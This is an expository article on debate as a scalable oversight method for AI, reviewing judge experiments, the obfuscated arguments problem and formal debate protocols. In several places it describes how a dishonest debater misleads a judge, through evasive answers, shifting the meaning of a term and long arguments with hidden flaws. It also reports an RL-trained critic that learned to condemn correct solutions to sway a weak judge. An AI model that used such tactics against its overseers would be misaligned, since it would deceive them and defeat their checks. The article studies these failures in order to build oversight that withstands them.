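People who were more confident were right more often here. Of the people who read debates on the subtopic they were asked about, 61.3 per cent were right, compared with 75 per cent of those who put their confidence at 85 or more out of 100. Liu and colleagues found no such relationship in their detective stories, where one side used rhetorical tricks that the other could not answer. Confidence may be a better guide to accuracy when neither side is manipulating the judge.

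Most of the models already knew the answers, so they could learn little from the debates. The researchers therefore also instructed models to adopt a true or a false general belief. When given false beliefs, Claude Sonnet 4 chose correctly 13.1 per cent of the time before the debate and 8.1 per cent afterwards. Gemini 2.5 Pro improved from 3.5 to 20.2 per cent under the same conditions. The instructions were to answer from the assigned viewpoint and to abandon it if given strong enough reasons. A model that kept its false belief may have been following the first instruction, so these figures are poor evidence of how it would treat a belief of its own.

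*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman et al., 2025) studied a harder kind of prior belief, using debates about COVID-19 and climate change, on which many people have firm views. Carro and colleagues compare the two experiments and report that people gained less from debate in the earlier one, though they started out more accurate. Models did better than people in both. Giving model judges a persona improved their accuracy in the earlier experiment, but in the later one, personas and assigned beliefs lowered it to about the level of people.

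### Groups of judges

Carro and colleagues also combined individuals' judgments into group decisions. With a simple majority vote, accuracy rose from 43.1 per cent before the debate to 62.5 per cent after it. With votes weighted by confidence, it rose from 45.8 to 65.3 per cent, the best result of any method they tried with people. They reanalysed existing answers, so nobody has yet tested weighted voting on new groups.

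Voting magnifies whatever tendency the individuals have. Suppose three judges decide independently and each has a 60 per cent chance of being right. The chance that at least two are right is

0.6³ + 3 × 0.6² × 0.4 = 0.648,

or about 65 per cent. If each has only a 40 per cent chance, the majority is right about 35 per cent of the time. The debate moved people from below 50 per cent to above it, so voting magnified the improvement. It would do the opposite for an argument that misled most judges.

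Discussion did not improve people's accuracy. Members of the discussion groups were right 63.0 per cent of the time after reading a debate and 62.2 per cent of the time after talking it over.

Discussion could make model judges less accurate. In panels of three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 with assigned beliefs, requiring a consensus lowered accuracy from 49.0 to 44.0 per cent. Judges in the minority after the debate changed their answer during discussion much more often than judges in the majority. In these panels of identical models, minority judges who were right changed their answer more often than those who were wrong. A judge who notices the one bad inference in an argument may well be in the minority, so pressing the panel to agree could lose the most useful vote.

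Panels of seven judges drawn from different models improved from 58.3 to 64.3 per cent through discussion. These judges also had varied personas, so the improvement may not have come from using different models. Enlarging a panel from three judges to seven made no reliable difference with any method.

### Right answers and undiscovered flaws

All of these experiments score the judge's answer, so their accuracy figures don't measure how often the judge identified where an argument failed. In the experiment by Carro and colleagues, judges struggled mostly because they lacked knowledge, and a judge could choose the true statement after learning one fact, without evaluating a chain of reasoning.

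In the programming and puzzle transcripts, reviewers described between 30 and 75 per cent of the smallest Qwen judge's correct rejections as lucky, depending on the condition, because the judge had not done the work that would justify them. Macro-F1 counts these rejections the same as justified ones.

A wrong argument can also lead to a right answer, as Kempe's did. In trial debates on mathematics, Elasky and colleagues found a solution that reached the correct number but relied on an unproved claim that the best sequence fell by equal amounts. The critic accepted the claim and moved on to the arithmetic. Scoring only the final number would have made the critic's approval look like a success. For this reason, the researchers left mathematics out of their main results and suggested grading the reasoning against a rubric.

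Sometimes the benchmark's answer is wrong. In earlier trials by the same group on BigCodeBench, a collection of 1,140 programming tasks, debate appeared to make judges approve far more bad programs. The group traced this to faulty tests and ambiguous instructions, and an automated review flagged 57 per cent of the tasks. In one task, the instructions implied a list of ten dates, but the test passed only programs that produced nine. Both debaters wrote programs that produced ten, and the judge's approval was scored as an error.

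Letting the judge verify a few facts does not guarantee that it will judge the argument better. In an informal experiment posted online in 2026, two copies of Llama 3.3 70B debated questions about invented countries. The judge had not read the descriptions of the countries, but in some conditions it could ask another model whether the text supported particular claims. With a third copy of the model as judge, the dishonest side won 1.9 per cent of debates when the judge could not ask questions, 8.8 per cent when it could ask one and 5.3 per cent when it could ask five. A much smaller judge also did worse with questions than without.

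Most of the larger judge's new mistakes came from answers that wrongly cast doubt on the honest side, for instance because a claim was true in substance but included a detail missing from the text. The smaller judge usually failed by picking a true but irrelevant claim from the dishonest side, getting an answer that confirmed it, and concluding that the dishonest side had the better argument. This is the same error as accepting a whole argument because one of its steps is correct.

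The debaters in all these experiments argued in ordinary prose, and no rule required them to state which claims their conclusion depended on. *Investigating the limits of free-form debate as a scalable oversight strategy* (Tan, Tsyplenkov and colleagues, 2026) examines debates of this kind. Michael and colleagues had already raised the possibility that, on some questions, both sides would do best by making arguments too complex for the judge to understand, and the debate would end in a stalemate.

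## Arguments whose flaw neither debater can find

In 2019 and 2020, a team at OpenAI that included Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano tried to write debate rules under which the honest side would nearly always win. Two people who understood physics stood in for the AI debaters. One honestly defended the right answer to a problem, and the other defended a wrong answer using whatever tactics worked. The judge knew much less physics than either debater.

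The questions came from the book *Thinking Physics*. One is whether the water level falls, stays the same or rises when a floating ice cube with a large air bubble in it melts. (It stays the same.) In *Writeup*, Barnes, Christiano and colleagues set a target of more than 90 per cent correct verdicts, with at most ten minutes for each debate. They wanted honesty to have a clear advantage, which a small statistical improvement over some baseline would not have shown.

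### Rules for pinning a debater down

At first the debaters took turns writing free-form statements of up to 350 characters. The team began with judges hired online, who tended to rush, and then tried clever, motivated judges who could question the debaters and spent about an hour on each debate. Even these judges were not reliable. The dishonest debater could ignore a question, pretend not to understand it or change the subject, and the judge lost track of which objections still needed an answer. In a debate about icebergs, the honest debater asked whether the water level would stay the same if the ice were denser in some places than in others. The opponent asked what that meant and then posed a new question.

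The team responded by giving debates a fixed structure. Each debater supports an answer with a few short claims and objects to the other's claims. One disputed objection becomes the subject of the next round, and whoever wins the last round wins the debate. A debater who wants to choose which objection to pursue must give up a small part of their score. Barnes explained to Filan that an honest debater who knows where the mistake is can keep giving up points because exposing it will win them back, whereas a dishonest debater attacking a sound argument will lose points without finding a mistake.

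This structure created a new problem, because a dishonest debater could suggest a false conclusion using only true claims. If the debate had to continue on one of those claims, the honest debater would have nothing to attack. Barnes and Christiano's *Debate update* describes the rule that the team added in response. Every round also includes the question of which answer is better, given everything both sides have said in that round. The honest debater can choose to debate that question and argue that the claims do not support the answer. In the monitor example, an opponent could not attack the premise that each failure was caught by some monitor, because it is true, but under this rule could attack the step from that premise to a single monitor that catches everything.

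Arguments that shifted the meaning of a term needed a different rule. One dishonest debater argued that "the iceberg" floats lower once its air has escaped, and that water spills over because the iceberg's displacement (the amount of water it pushes aside) has increased. The ice alone does displace more water, but that doesn't make the water spill over. The water would spill over if the ice and air together displaced more, but they don't. The debater could use "the iceberg" in either sense, depending on which part of the argument was under attack. An opponent could not reliably explain this in 250 characters to a judge who found the physics confusing.

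Cross-examination was the response to this problem. The system saves a copy of a debater when it makes a statement, and the opponent can later ask that copy what the statement meant. The copy doesn't know which part of the argument is under attack, so it can't tailor its answer. If it says "only the ice", the honest debater attacks the conclusion, and if it says "the ice and the air", the honest debater attacks the claim that displacement increases. If several copies give different answers, the honest debater shows the judge the contradiction. People can't be copied, so in one version for human debaters, the questions go to a teammate who has read the debate only up to that statement.

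The rules also had to avoid rewarding overconfidence. Suppose a claim has a 98 per cent chance of being true, and the honest debater says so while the opponent says 99.99 per cent. If the debater who gave the higher probability to the actual outcome wins, the opponent wins 98 per cent of the time. The team switched to a score based on the logarithm of the probability. The opponent then scores about 0.02 more than the honest debater when the claim is true but about 5.3 less when it is false, which averages to about 0.09 less per claim.

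The team wanted judges who read carefully but would still find the debates hard, so it accepted only people who answered all five questions on a short critical-reasoning test correctly and got at least one easy physics problem wrong.

### A wrong argument that nobody could fault

Barnes played both sides of a debate about two pipes squirting water. She knew that without friction the water must squirt equally far from both, because otherwise someone could build a perpetual motion machine. But she could also argue for the wrong answer using Bernoulli's principle, that pressure is lower where a fluid flows faster. The principle seemed to imply that one pipe had higher pressure and would therefore squirt water farther. As the honest debater, Barnes was fairly sure this argument was wrong, but she could not find the flaw.

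She could have offered the judge the argument about perpetual motion instead. But the judge would have had to weigh one large argument against another, which debate is supposed to avoid by reducing the dispute to one small claim. Under the rules at the time, an argument counted as correct if the opponent could not show a flaw in it.

In the obfuscated arguments problem, which Barnes and Christiano named in December 2020, both debaters know that a conclusion is false, but neither knows which steps in the argument for it are flawed. The argument is large, and a few flawed steps make it invalid. The honest debater can say only that each step has a small chance of being wrong. The problem arises only if the honest debater also cannot convince the judge that someone would have found a flaw if there were one.

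The simplest illustration uses RSA-2048, a number with 2,048 binary digits that is the product of two large primes. The primes are very hard to find, but quick tests can show that the number is not prime. Suppose the debate is about whether it has any factors besides 1 and itself. The honest debater says it does, reports the result of such a test, and proves that the test is reliable. The dishonest debater says it doesn't. If it did, at least one prime factor would be no larger than the number's square root, so the dishonest debater picks some number X and claims that there is no prime factor up to X, and none between X and the square root.

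One of these two claims is false, but the honest debater doesn't know which. Someone who always knew which part of the range to object to could keep halving it and find the factor in about a thousand steps. (Barnes and Christiano state the two claims slightly differently, as no prime factor below X and none above it. That version doesn't quite work, because one of the primes is below the square root and the other above it, so the size of X alone reveals a false claim.)

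The dishonest debater can likewise complain that some step in the proof of the test must be wrong, although nobody can say which. Each debater then claims that the other's argument contains an error but can't locate it.

Barnes and Christiano did not think that this example would defeat debate in practice. The two arguments look very different, and the honest debater could probably persuade the judge that checking the proof is much easier than finding the factors. If so, failing to find an error in the proof would be good evidence that there is none, while failing to find a factor would be only weak evidence that none exists. A judge might even be able to check the whole proof. Barnes and Christiano worried more about arguments without such an obvious difference, and pointed out that mathematicians have believed some incorrect proofs for years, as they did Kempe's.

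### Why a few checks say so little

Suppose that an argument has 200 steps, its conclusion depends on all of them, and one is flawed. A judge who checks ten steps at random has a 10 in 200 chance of finding the flaw, or 5 per cent. The other 95 per cent of the time, all ten steps are fine, just as they would be in a sound argument. If the judge began by thinking it equally likely that the argument was sound or had one flaw, then after ten clean steps the probability that it is sound is

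0.5 ÷ (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.95) ≈ 0.51.

The judge has moved from 50 per cent to 51. To reach 95 per cent, the judge would have to check 190 of the 200 steps.

Random checks work much better if a false conclusion would need many flawed steps. The table gives the figures for checking ten steps out of 200, with the judge again starting at 50 per cent.

| Flawed steps if the argument is unsound | Chance that ten checks find one | Probability that the argument is sound after ten clean checks |
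|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 51% |
| 5 | 23% | 56% |
| 20 | 66% | 75% |

A debate follows only one path through an argument, so it can do even worse than ten separate checks. Suppose an argument splits in two, and each part splits again, for ten rounds, giving 1,024 small claims, of which eight are false. If the honest debater has to guess which half to pursue each time, the chance of reaching a false claim is 8 in 1,024, or about 0.8 per cent. In the prime-counting game, Bob always reached a false claim because he could tell at every turn which half was false.

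Barnes and colleagues describe a version of the counting game in which Bob can't find the error in Alice's count. Suppose Alice and Bob both know the true total for the whole range, but can count exactly only in short ranges and must estimate in longer ones. Alice claims 16 too many and spreads the excess evenly, so each half is about 8 too high and each quarter about 4. Bob knows the total is wrong, but if his estimate for half the range could easily be off by 100, he can't tell which half contains more of the error. By the time the ranges are short enough to count, there may be thousands of them and only about 16 errors, so the count Bob finally checks will probably be right.

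### Why honest arguments look the same

Barnes and Christiano found that honest arguments could look much like the long, fragile ones dishonest debaters made, so a judge could not simply reject all such arguments. They drew less than half of an honest argument for one of the physics questions, and that part already had around 30 claims. The debaters disagreed most about one of the smallest claims when one put its probability at nearly 100 per cent and the other at 96. A judge would often have had to be at least 99 per cent confident to favour the honest side, which Barnes and Christiano thought was probably unreasonable to expect.

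Even that confidence would not have established the conclusion. If the complete argument had 60 claims, all of them necessary to the conclusion, and the judge was 99 per cent sure of each, Adams's theorem would guarantee only that the conclusion had at least a 40 per cent chance of being true. In another honest argument, about icebergs, the honest side would probably have lost if the debate had come down to one particular claim, and would have had to restructure that part.

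Honest debaters need long arguments because the reasons they believe a claim may not convince a beginner. A physicist who has solved hundreds of similar problems may see at once that a new one is easier to solve by thinking about energy than about forces. In a debate, the physicist must either justify that instinct or set out the whole calculation without it. The written argument then no longer follows the physicist's thinking, so the physicist may be no better than anyone else at finding an error in it.

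The honest debaters may not have had to argue this way. They might have done better with several short, independent arguments for the same answer, so that one mistake would not have ruined the case. A handful of physics questions is too few to show how often such arguments are available.

### What debaters with limited computing power can verify

Under the original theorem, debate can settle any question in PSPACE. Cross-examination extends this in theory to NEXP, a class that includes questions whose proofs may be exponentially long. Both results assume debaters with unlimited computing power, who can find a flaw in an argument of any size. Irving and colleagues knew that real debaters would be limited. They hoped that a model could use its own concepts to find the flaw in an argument far too large to search.

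After the physics debates, Barnes and Christiano concluded that this had been too optimistic. If the debaters can do only a polynomial amount of computation, they wrote, debate can be trusted only for questions in the class MA. For these questions, an adviser can supply a proof that a judge can check in polynomial time, using random choices, with little chance of error. MA contains NP and is widely believed to be much smaller than PSPACE. The honest debater has to be able to write out the whole argument, which rules out the exponentially large arguments that had made the theorem attractive.

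Debate could still be useful within these limits. Training uses so much computation that a model could completely search some arguments that are much too long for a person to check. A judge could also trust an argument that would still hold if a few of its steps were wrong. But Barnes and Christiano believed many important decisions have no supporting argument of either kind. Experts are often justified in being 90 per cent confident of a claim they could not prove to a layperson, step by step, with the same confidence.

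In later work, Buhl and colleagues call this problem the main way a debate could give a different result from examining the whole argument. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes an opponent who can do no better than guess at random.

### Could an honest debater show that a flaw would have been found?

Readers of *Debate update* suggested several solutions. In one, both debaters write out their full arguments first, then quote from each other's to expose a contradiction or an unsupported statement. Barnes agreed that this would work and said it was close to how she expected debate to run in practice. But it helps only when the whole argument is short enough to write down, so it does not extend debate beyond the complexity class MA.

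Another reader suggested that the honest debater should start a new debate about whether the opponent's argument is obfuscated. Barnes thought this was the obvious next step, but she worried that the honest debater's suspicion might rest on experience, such as a feeling that this approach to a physics problem usually gets messy. That is hard to justify to a judge who has never solved such a problem. An opponent could also express the same suspicion about a sound argument.

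In 2024, *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* proposed a way to test such suspicions. When one debater splits a problem into parts, the other may challenge the first to solve a related problem, built around an answer that only the challenger knows. With RSA-2048, for example, the honest debater could secretly multiply two large primes and ask which part of the range contains the smaller one. If the dishonest debater can't say, the judge learns that nobody could be expected to find a factor this way, so the failure to find one in RSA-2048 is not evidence that there is none. Likewise, a debater defending a proof could show that any errors in it could be found by locating one that the opponent had planted in a similar proof.

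The most direct answer to the problem is to measure how likely the debaters are to notice a flaw when there is one. If the judge initially gives the argument a 50 per cent chance of being sound, and the debaters would find a flaw 90 per cent of the time, a failed search would raise that chance to about 91 per cent. If they would find a flaw only 5 per cent of the time, a failed search would raise it to about 51 per cent.

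However, the test is only as good as the match between the planted problem and the real one. Nearly any product of two large primes is similar enough to RSA-2048, but it is much harder to say what would count as a similar argument about icebergs. A planted mistake may also be easier to spot than one that arose naturally. The proposal includes both cases where the method works and cases where it fails.

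Debate protocols can also withhold reward from arguments that nobody can assess. Partly for this reason, the *Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update* allowed debates to end undecided if neither side made a clear case. Formal protocols go further and penalise fragile arguments, but *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) acknowledges that its protocol must reject true conclusions along with false ones if their only support is fragile. According to *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026), no protocol can avoid the work of searching a fragile argument if it treats human judgement purely as a source of answers, with no further structure to exploit.

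### How often it happens

Some evidence suggests that people can produce such arguments at will, but it is weak. Barnes and Christiano thought they could construct one for every physics question they had been studying. But Barnes told Filan in 2021 that the team had mostly looked over the arguments and judged that someone could get good at making them with practice. She said they "haven't robustly experimentally shown" that it can be done. They also had not systematically asked other experts to look for the flaws, and a physicist who had not helped write an argument might have found the error quickly.

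The tactic was also less clearly useful in debates without a fixed structure, where a dishonest debater could already succeed by being vague or changing the subject. A debater trained under loose rules might have little reason to learn it. Strict rules would remove the easier tricks and could make this tactic more attractive.

Nobody seems to have measured how often AI debaters make arguments whose flaw neither side can find. Critics often missed errors in the experiments on programs and puzzles, but a critic that approves a wrong solution usually mistakes it for a correct one. In an obfuscated argument, the opponent can tell that the conclusion is wrong but can't find the error. To detect this, researchers would have to ask the opposing model separately how likely the conclusion is to be true and which step is at fault, then look for cases where it is confident that the conclusion is wrong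 but is guessing at the faulty step.

Most of the failures researchers have reported are cruder. *Research update: RL on Debate Games* describes 2026 training on competition mathematics in which the critic learned to condemn correct solutions in harsh language, and a weak judge believed it. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) trained a very small model under a protocol designed to prevent obfuscated arguments, but the debaters fell into degenerate strategies, so the experiment provides little evidence about whether the protocol would work with capable debaters. Neither result gives much reassurance about obfuscated arguments, because a debater doesn't need an elaborate argument while a simple trick still works on the judge, and school competition problems have solutions short enough for a strong opponent to check in full.

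## Debate rules that penalise fragile arguments

Random checks rarely find a single flaw in a long argument. But if a conclusion would survive a few wrong sub-claims, it can be false only when many of them are wrong, and a debater who does not know where the flaws are can find one by picking sub-claims at random. Several protocols therefore penalise arguments that a few mistakes would overturn.

### Proofs whose errors show in many places

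In the 1990s, computer scientists discovered how to rewrite any formal proof so that any error shows up in many places. The rewritten version is called a probabilistically checkable proof. If the proof is wrong, a checker who reads only three randomly chosen bits has a fixed chance of noticing, however long the proof is. Repeating the check raises that chance as high as the checker likes.

A three-bit message such as 101 shows how rewriting can spread an error. Its bits form eight possible groups, counting the empty group, and the rewritten version lists whether each group contains an odd number of 1s. Changing one bit of the message changes the entry for every group that includes that bit, which is four of the eight. The lists for any two different messages differ in exactly half their entries, so comparing them at one random position reveals the difference half the time. The list doubles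 in length with every extra bit, so practical encodings are more compact. They also have to let the checker test whether the list is correctly built.

This kind of rewriting requires an exact mathematical rule for what counts as a correct step. In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) explain why it doesn't work for human judgment. People can judge whether a study has a serious flaw, but nobody can write out the procedure they use. Theorists call such a source of answers a black box. For computations that consult a black box, the theorem behind probabilistically checkable proofs is false, and so is the theorem that a single untrusted adviser can convince a limited checker of the correct answer to any problem in PSPACE. The original theorem about two debaters still holds.

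Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, looked for cases where a single adviser is enough. They cite a proof that no single-adviser method works for every computation that queries a black box, because the result may depend on every answer, in which case the checker has to check them all. Their own methods work when the result stays the same even if a small fraction ε of the answers is wrong. The checker in the most efficient method needs a number of human judgments proportional to 1/ε, regardless of how many the whole computation uses.

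Chen and colleagues suggest making computations robust by asking several people each question and taking the majority answer. This guards against one person's slip, but it doesn't spread errors through the whole argument as the rewritten proof does. If a conclusion depends on 1,000 questions and five people answer each, three wrong answers out of 5,000 can still overturn it if they are all to the same question, so the robustness has to come from the way the argument supports its conclusion.

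### Doubly-efficient debate

In doubly-efficient debate, Alice writes out her whole argument, Bob names one step he thinks is wrong, and the judge checks only that step. The honest debater needs only polynomial computation, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power, and the judge needs far less. If people's judgments are predictable, the judge needs to collect only a small, fixed number of them, however long the argument is. The method also works when Alice has to find the solution herself, as long as she can write an argument for it that a person could check given enough time.

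This protocol can handle a fragile argument because Bob can read every step and find the only bad one, while the judge reads very little. Brown-Cohen and colleagues (2026) define the debate query complexity of a question as the smallest number of bits that a judge must read to decide it correctly. If the answer depends on all n bits of the input, the judge must read at least log₂ n bits, or about 20 for a million-bit input. A judge who reads 20 bits, choosing each based on the previous ones, can reach only about a million different places, so reading fewer would leave some of the input with no effect on the verdict. Letting the judge choose at random reduces the number by at most about three bits. But these results assume debaters with unlimited computing power, so they don't show how hard it is for Bob to find the step that the judge should read.

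People also disagree with one another, so Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras give a second version in which each judgment has a probability. Suppose someone asks whether caffeine helps college students learn. Alice collects the studies, drops the flawed ones and analyses the rest. For one study she drops, she estimates that three-quarters of people would agree that it is clearly flawed. If Bob objects, human raters look at that study. Alice wins if close to three-quarters of them judge it clearly flawed, and Bob wins otherwise.

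When a judgment could go either way, the debaters draw the outcome at random using Alice's probability. In the original proposal, a dishonest Alice could choose a series of plausible outcomes that together were extremely improbable. To prevent this, each debater supplies a random number between 0 and 1 without seeing the other's. They add the two numbers, subtracting 1 if the total exceeds 1, and use the result to decide the outcome. The outcome is random as long as at least one debater follows the rules.

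Small errors in Alice's probabilities can still add up. If she shifts a thousand of them by a tenth of a percentage point each, no single shift looks wrong, but together they may decide the answer. The theorem therefore includes a limit K on how fast errors can grow. If no judgment's probability changes by more than δ, the probability of the final answer may change by at most K × δ. The number of human judgments needed grows with K², so the method saves work only if K is well below the square root of the number of steps. For an argument with a million steps, K must be well below 1,000.

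The theorem describes how the required work grows, but it is a poor guide to the actual amount. Even when K is 1, the published procedure has the judge collect about 20 million ratings of the disputed step. Theorists rarely try to keep such constants small, so a practical version could presumably use far fewer ratings.

A more basic limitation is that Alice must write out an argument that a person could check in full. For a large computer program, she would have to document how and why every part works. The original proposal was meant to handle arguments far too large to write down, because its debaters could follow a single branch.

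### Prover-estimator debate

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* describes a protocol that again follows one branch but no longer requires Bob to say which sub-claim is false. Alice, the prover, answers the question and splits her claim into sub-claims. Bob, the estimator, gives a probability for each. Alice then chooses a sub-claim whose probability she thinks is wrong, says whether it is too high or too low, and splits that sub-claim in turn. After a fixed number of rounds, human judgment settles the last sub-claim.

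Alice earns rewards by showing that Bob's estimates are inconsistent. Suppose Bob gives a claim a 30 per cent chance of being true, and Alice says that this is too low. She splits the claim into sub-claims, and Bob's probabilities for these imply a 70 per cent chance. Alice gains 0.4 times the round's weight, and Bob loses the same amount. If she had said "too high", she would have lost that amount. In the last round, the human verdict replaces Bob's new estimate. The weights increase each round, so if Bob lies consistently at first, an honest Alice can more than recover her losses when he finally contradicts himself or the human judge.

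These rules change what happens when neither debater can find a flaw. Suppose Alice splits a false claim into ten sub-claims, exactly one of which is false, and neither debater knows which. Bob can say that one of the ten is false and give each a 10 per cent chance of being the false one. This agrees with his view that the main claim is false, so Alice gains nothing from comparing the two. She must then choose a sub-claim where Bob is wrong. Because she can't find the flaw either, she will probably choose a true sub-claim, which Bob gave a 90 per cent chance of being true, so he is off by only 10 points. If she hides the flaw the same way in the next round, he will be off by about 1 point, and her reward will be tiny.

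Few arguments are this symmetrical, so the proof has to show that Bob can find suitable probabilities in general. It relies on indistinguishability, which means Alice cannot tell, on average over many questions, whether a set of answers is the truth or a random draw from Bob's probabilities. The proof starts with a Bob who considers every combination of answers equally likely. Whenever Alice has a test that distinguishes his estimates from the truth, he shifts them in the direction the test indicates. A standard result limits how many of these corrections he needs, so the final Bob uses only moderately more computation than Alice.

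Nobody could carry out this procedure, because every correction requires knowing the true answers. The proof shows that a good enough Bob exists, but training would still have to find him. The limit on his computation also grows more than eightfold with each additional sub-claim per round, so the guarantee is useful only if Alice splits her claims into a few parts at a time.

Bob could abuse the same flexibility against an honest Alice. If a true claim needs ten true sub-claims, he can insist that it is false while giving each sub-claim a 90 per cent chance of being true. Each estimate is only slightly wrong, so Alice has little to expose. The protocol therefore guarantees that an honest Alice will do well only if her argument is stable. Imagine altering the correct answers to the sub-claims at random, with each answer having at most a probability ε of changing. The argument is stable with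 parameter ρ if the conclusion then changes with probability at most

ρ × ε.

The alterations may depend on one another, as when exactly one of ten sub-claims changes. If a conclusion needs all n of its sub-claims, the probability that it changes can be as high as n × ε, the same sum that Adams's theorem gives for uncertain premises. So ρ equals n for such an argument. An earlier version of the research defined stability incorrectly, which caused an error in its main theorem. The July 2026 version corrects this error.

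Suppose ρ is 4 and the debate goes three levels deep. An honest Alice who can answer all the sub-claims will earn at least 1/4⁴, or 1/256, on average. If Alice is right only half the time, a suitable Bob can limit her to about half of that. Training would have to detect this small difference in average reward when a single round can be worth up to 1.

The guarantee against false answers does not require stability, but it holds only on average, so Alice might still win with a false answer to an occasional question. It also assumes that Bob has adapted to Alice's particular strategy. To come closer to this in practice, the researchers recommend updating Bob several times for each update to Alice.

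### Limiting an argument's sensitivity

In 2026, Li and colleagues published a simpler protocol for the same class of arguments, with a stronger guarantee. Alice splits her claim into sub-claims and says which are true. Her answers must imply her conclusion under a rule agreed in advance, such as a majority vote. Bob can object that the conclusion is too sensitive to errors in the sub-claims, and if he is right, Alice loses immediately. Otherwise he picks one sub-claim at random and the debate continues there. After a fixed number of rounds, a person judges the claim that remains, and Alice wins if her answer to it was right.

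For example, Alice might defend a statistical assumption by saying that most published papers on the subject support it. Suppose there are 99 papers and she says that 66 of them, or two-thirds, do. If most papers do not support the assumption, at most 49 do, so Alice is lying about at least 17 of the 66. If Bob picks one of the 66 at random, he has at least a 17 in 66 chance of picking a lie, slightly better than 1 in 4.

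Suppose instead that Alice says 50 of the 99 papers support the assumption. A single lie would be enough to give her a false majority, and Bob would have to check all 50 papers to be sure of finding it. Under the new rules, he can object and win without checking any.

To measure sensitivity in general, Bob gives each sub-claim a weight of zero or more. The weights in any set of answers whose reversal would overturn the conclusion must add up to at least 1. The sensitivity is the smallest total weight that meets this condition. Using weights with that total, Bob picks one sub-claim with probability proportional to its weight. If Alice's conclusion is false, correcting all her wrong answers would overturn it, so those answers have a combined weight of at least 1. Bob therefore picks one of them with probability at least 1 divided by the sensitivity, even if he can't judge any sub-claim himself.

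The earlier argument about driving to work gets the same weights as in the refined version of Adams's theorem, 1 for the open road and ½ for each of the two cars. These weights add up to 2, so Bob asks about the road half the time and about each car a quarter of the time. The table gives the sensitivity of this and other arguments, assuming in each case that Alice's conclusion is false.

| Alice's argument | Sensitivity | Lowest chance that Bob picks a false sub-claim |
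|---|---|---|
| Any one of five separate arguments is enough, and all five are sound | 1 | 100% |
| The road is open and at least one of two cars works | 2 | 50% |
| Most of 99 papers agree, because 66 do | 3.9 | 26% |
| Most of 99 papers agree, because 50 do | 50 | 2% |
| All 99 sub-claims are necessary, and all are true | 99 | 1% |

If the sensitivity is at most ρ in each of d rounds, Bob follows a false claim all the way to the human judge with probability at least 1/ρᵈ. With a sensitivity of 4 and three rounds, that minimum is 1 in 64. The chance that 190 separate runs all miss is then (63/64)¹⁹⁰, or about 5 per cent, so about 190 runs expose a false answer 95 per cent of the time. If Alice splits each claim into 99 parts, the full tree has 99³ = 970,299 final claims.

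Unlike the guarantee for prover-estimator debate, this one holds for every individual question. It also holds whatever the other debater does. An honest Alice with a suitable argument always wins, and an honest Bob has at least the stated chance of catching a false answer. Bob's job is also easier, because he only has to understand how the sub-claims support the conclusion.

The protocol's biggest assumption is that the agreed rule gives the right conclusion whenever the answers to the sub-claims are right, and that people can see that it does. If 66 papers really do support a drug but all come from the same faulty laboratory, every sub-claim is true and Bob's random checks would find nothing, but the conclusion may still be false. The monitor example also has a true premise, and the protocol rejects the step to a single monitor only if the people who agreed on the rule recognise that step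 as invalid. The protocol defends against false sub-claims that nobody can locate, but people must still decide whether true sub-claims would establish the conclusion.

### Long deductions

A conclusion that needs all its sub-claims has the highest possible sensitivity, which rules out most long proofs. If an honest argument in the physics debates had 60 claims and needed all of them, its sensitivity would be 60, and Bob could win by objecting to it even though every claim was true.

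Alice cannot avoid this by splitting the proof more gradually. Suppose she halves a proof of 1,024 steps ten times, once per round. The sensitivity is only 2 in each round, so Bob has no grounds to object. But if one step is wrong, each run has only a 1 in 1,024 chance of reaching it. Finding the error 95 per cent of the time would take about 3,070 runs, three times the number of checks needed to check every step once.

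Legal contracts have the same problem as proofs. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras use them to motivate doubly-efficient debate, because a misplaced comma in a contract has cost companies and governments millions of dollars. The claim that a contract contains no costly mistake is true only if every clause is free of one, so it is about as sensitive to a single error as a claim can be. Doubly-efficient debate can handle this claim because Bob reads the entire contract, but a protocol that relies on random picks cannot.

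Sometimes Alice can replace a fragile argument with a robust one. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* describes a programmer who supplies many tests of a program. No single test is strong evidence, but together they make it likely that the program behaves as intended. This is weaker than a proof, since the program may still fail on an untested input. An honest Alice could also offer several independent arguments for one answer. If she has no robust argument, she cannot win even with a true answer.

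Both groups of researchers defend the restriction by arguing that people should distrust an argument that works only if many imprecise judgments are exactly right. Adams's theorem supports them, because small doubts about many premises add up. The defence is much weaker for mathematics, where each step can be practically certain. The prover-estimator debate paper suggests having a computer check mathematical sub-claims and using debate for the rest.

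### Why better rules would need to know more about people

Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do much better while treating human judgment as a black box. Suppose an argument has a sensitivity of at least ρ in each of d rounds. To be right with a probability of at least 1 − e, a checker must look up at least

(1 − 2e) × ρᵈ

human judgments. For a sensitivity of 4, three rounds and 95 per cent reliability, this is 0.9 × 64, or about 58. The protocol needs about 190 runs in the same case, so someone might reduce the cost severalfold, but not change how it grows with sensitivity and depth.

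Suppose Alice presents the same argument in two worlds. In the first, all her answers are right. In the second, just enough are wrong to reverse the conclusion, and people's judgments are otherwise identical. A checker who doesn't look at any of the wrong answers cannot tell the two worlds apart. A sensitive argument has many places where those few wrong answers could be, so however the checker chooses where to look, he will rarely check some of them.

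The limit applies to Bob's work as well as the judge's. Bob could go through all 970,299 final claims himself, predicting what people would say about each, and show the judge a single false one, as in doubly-efficient debate. This would take very little human effort but an enormous amount of work from Bob.

The proof also assumes that the final claims are all different questions and that the answer to one reveals nothing about the others. In practice the claims may be related, since a debater who misuses a formula once has probably misused it elsewhere. A protocol that exploited such patterns might beat the limit. Chen and colleagues show how much structure can help, with a method that needs only one query if the black box follows a certain simple kind of algebraic formula, but no such formula is known for human judgment. Li and colleagues also suggest making more use of Bob's ability to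 solve the same problems as Alice. Their protocol ignores this ability, whereas the earlier proposal to plant errors in similar problems relies on it.

### When the judge is wrong

All these results assume the judge's answers are correct, or correct on average. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026) point out in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* that much of debate theory uses human judgments to define what is true. They study a person who questions a single language model and may make mistakes while checking its answers. Each additional check makes it harder for a false claim to pass, but also gives the person another chance to reject a true claim by mistake.

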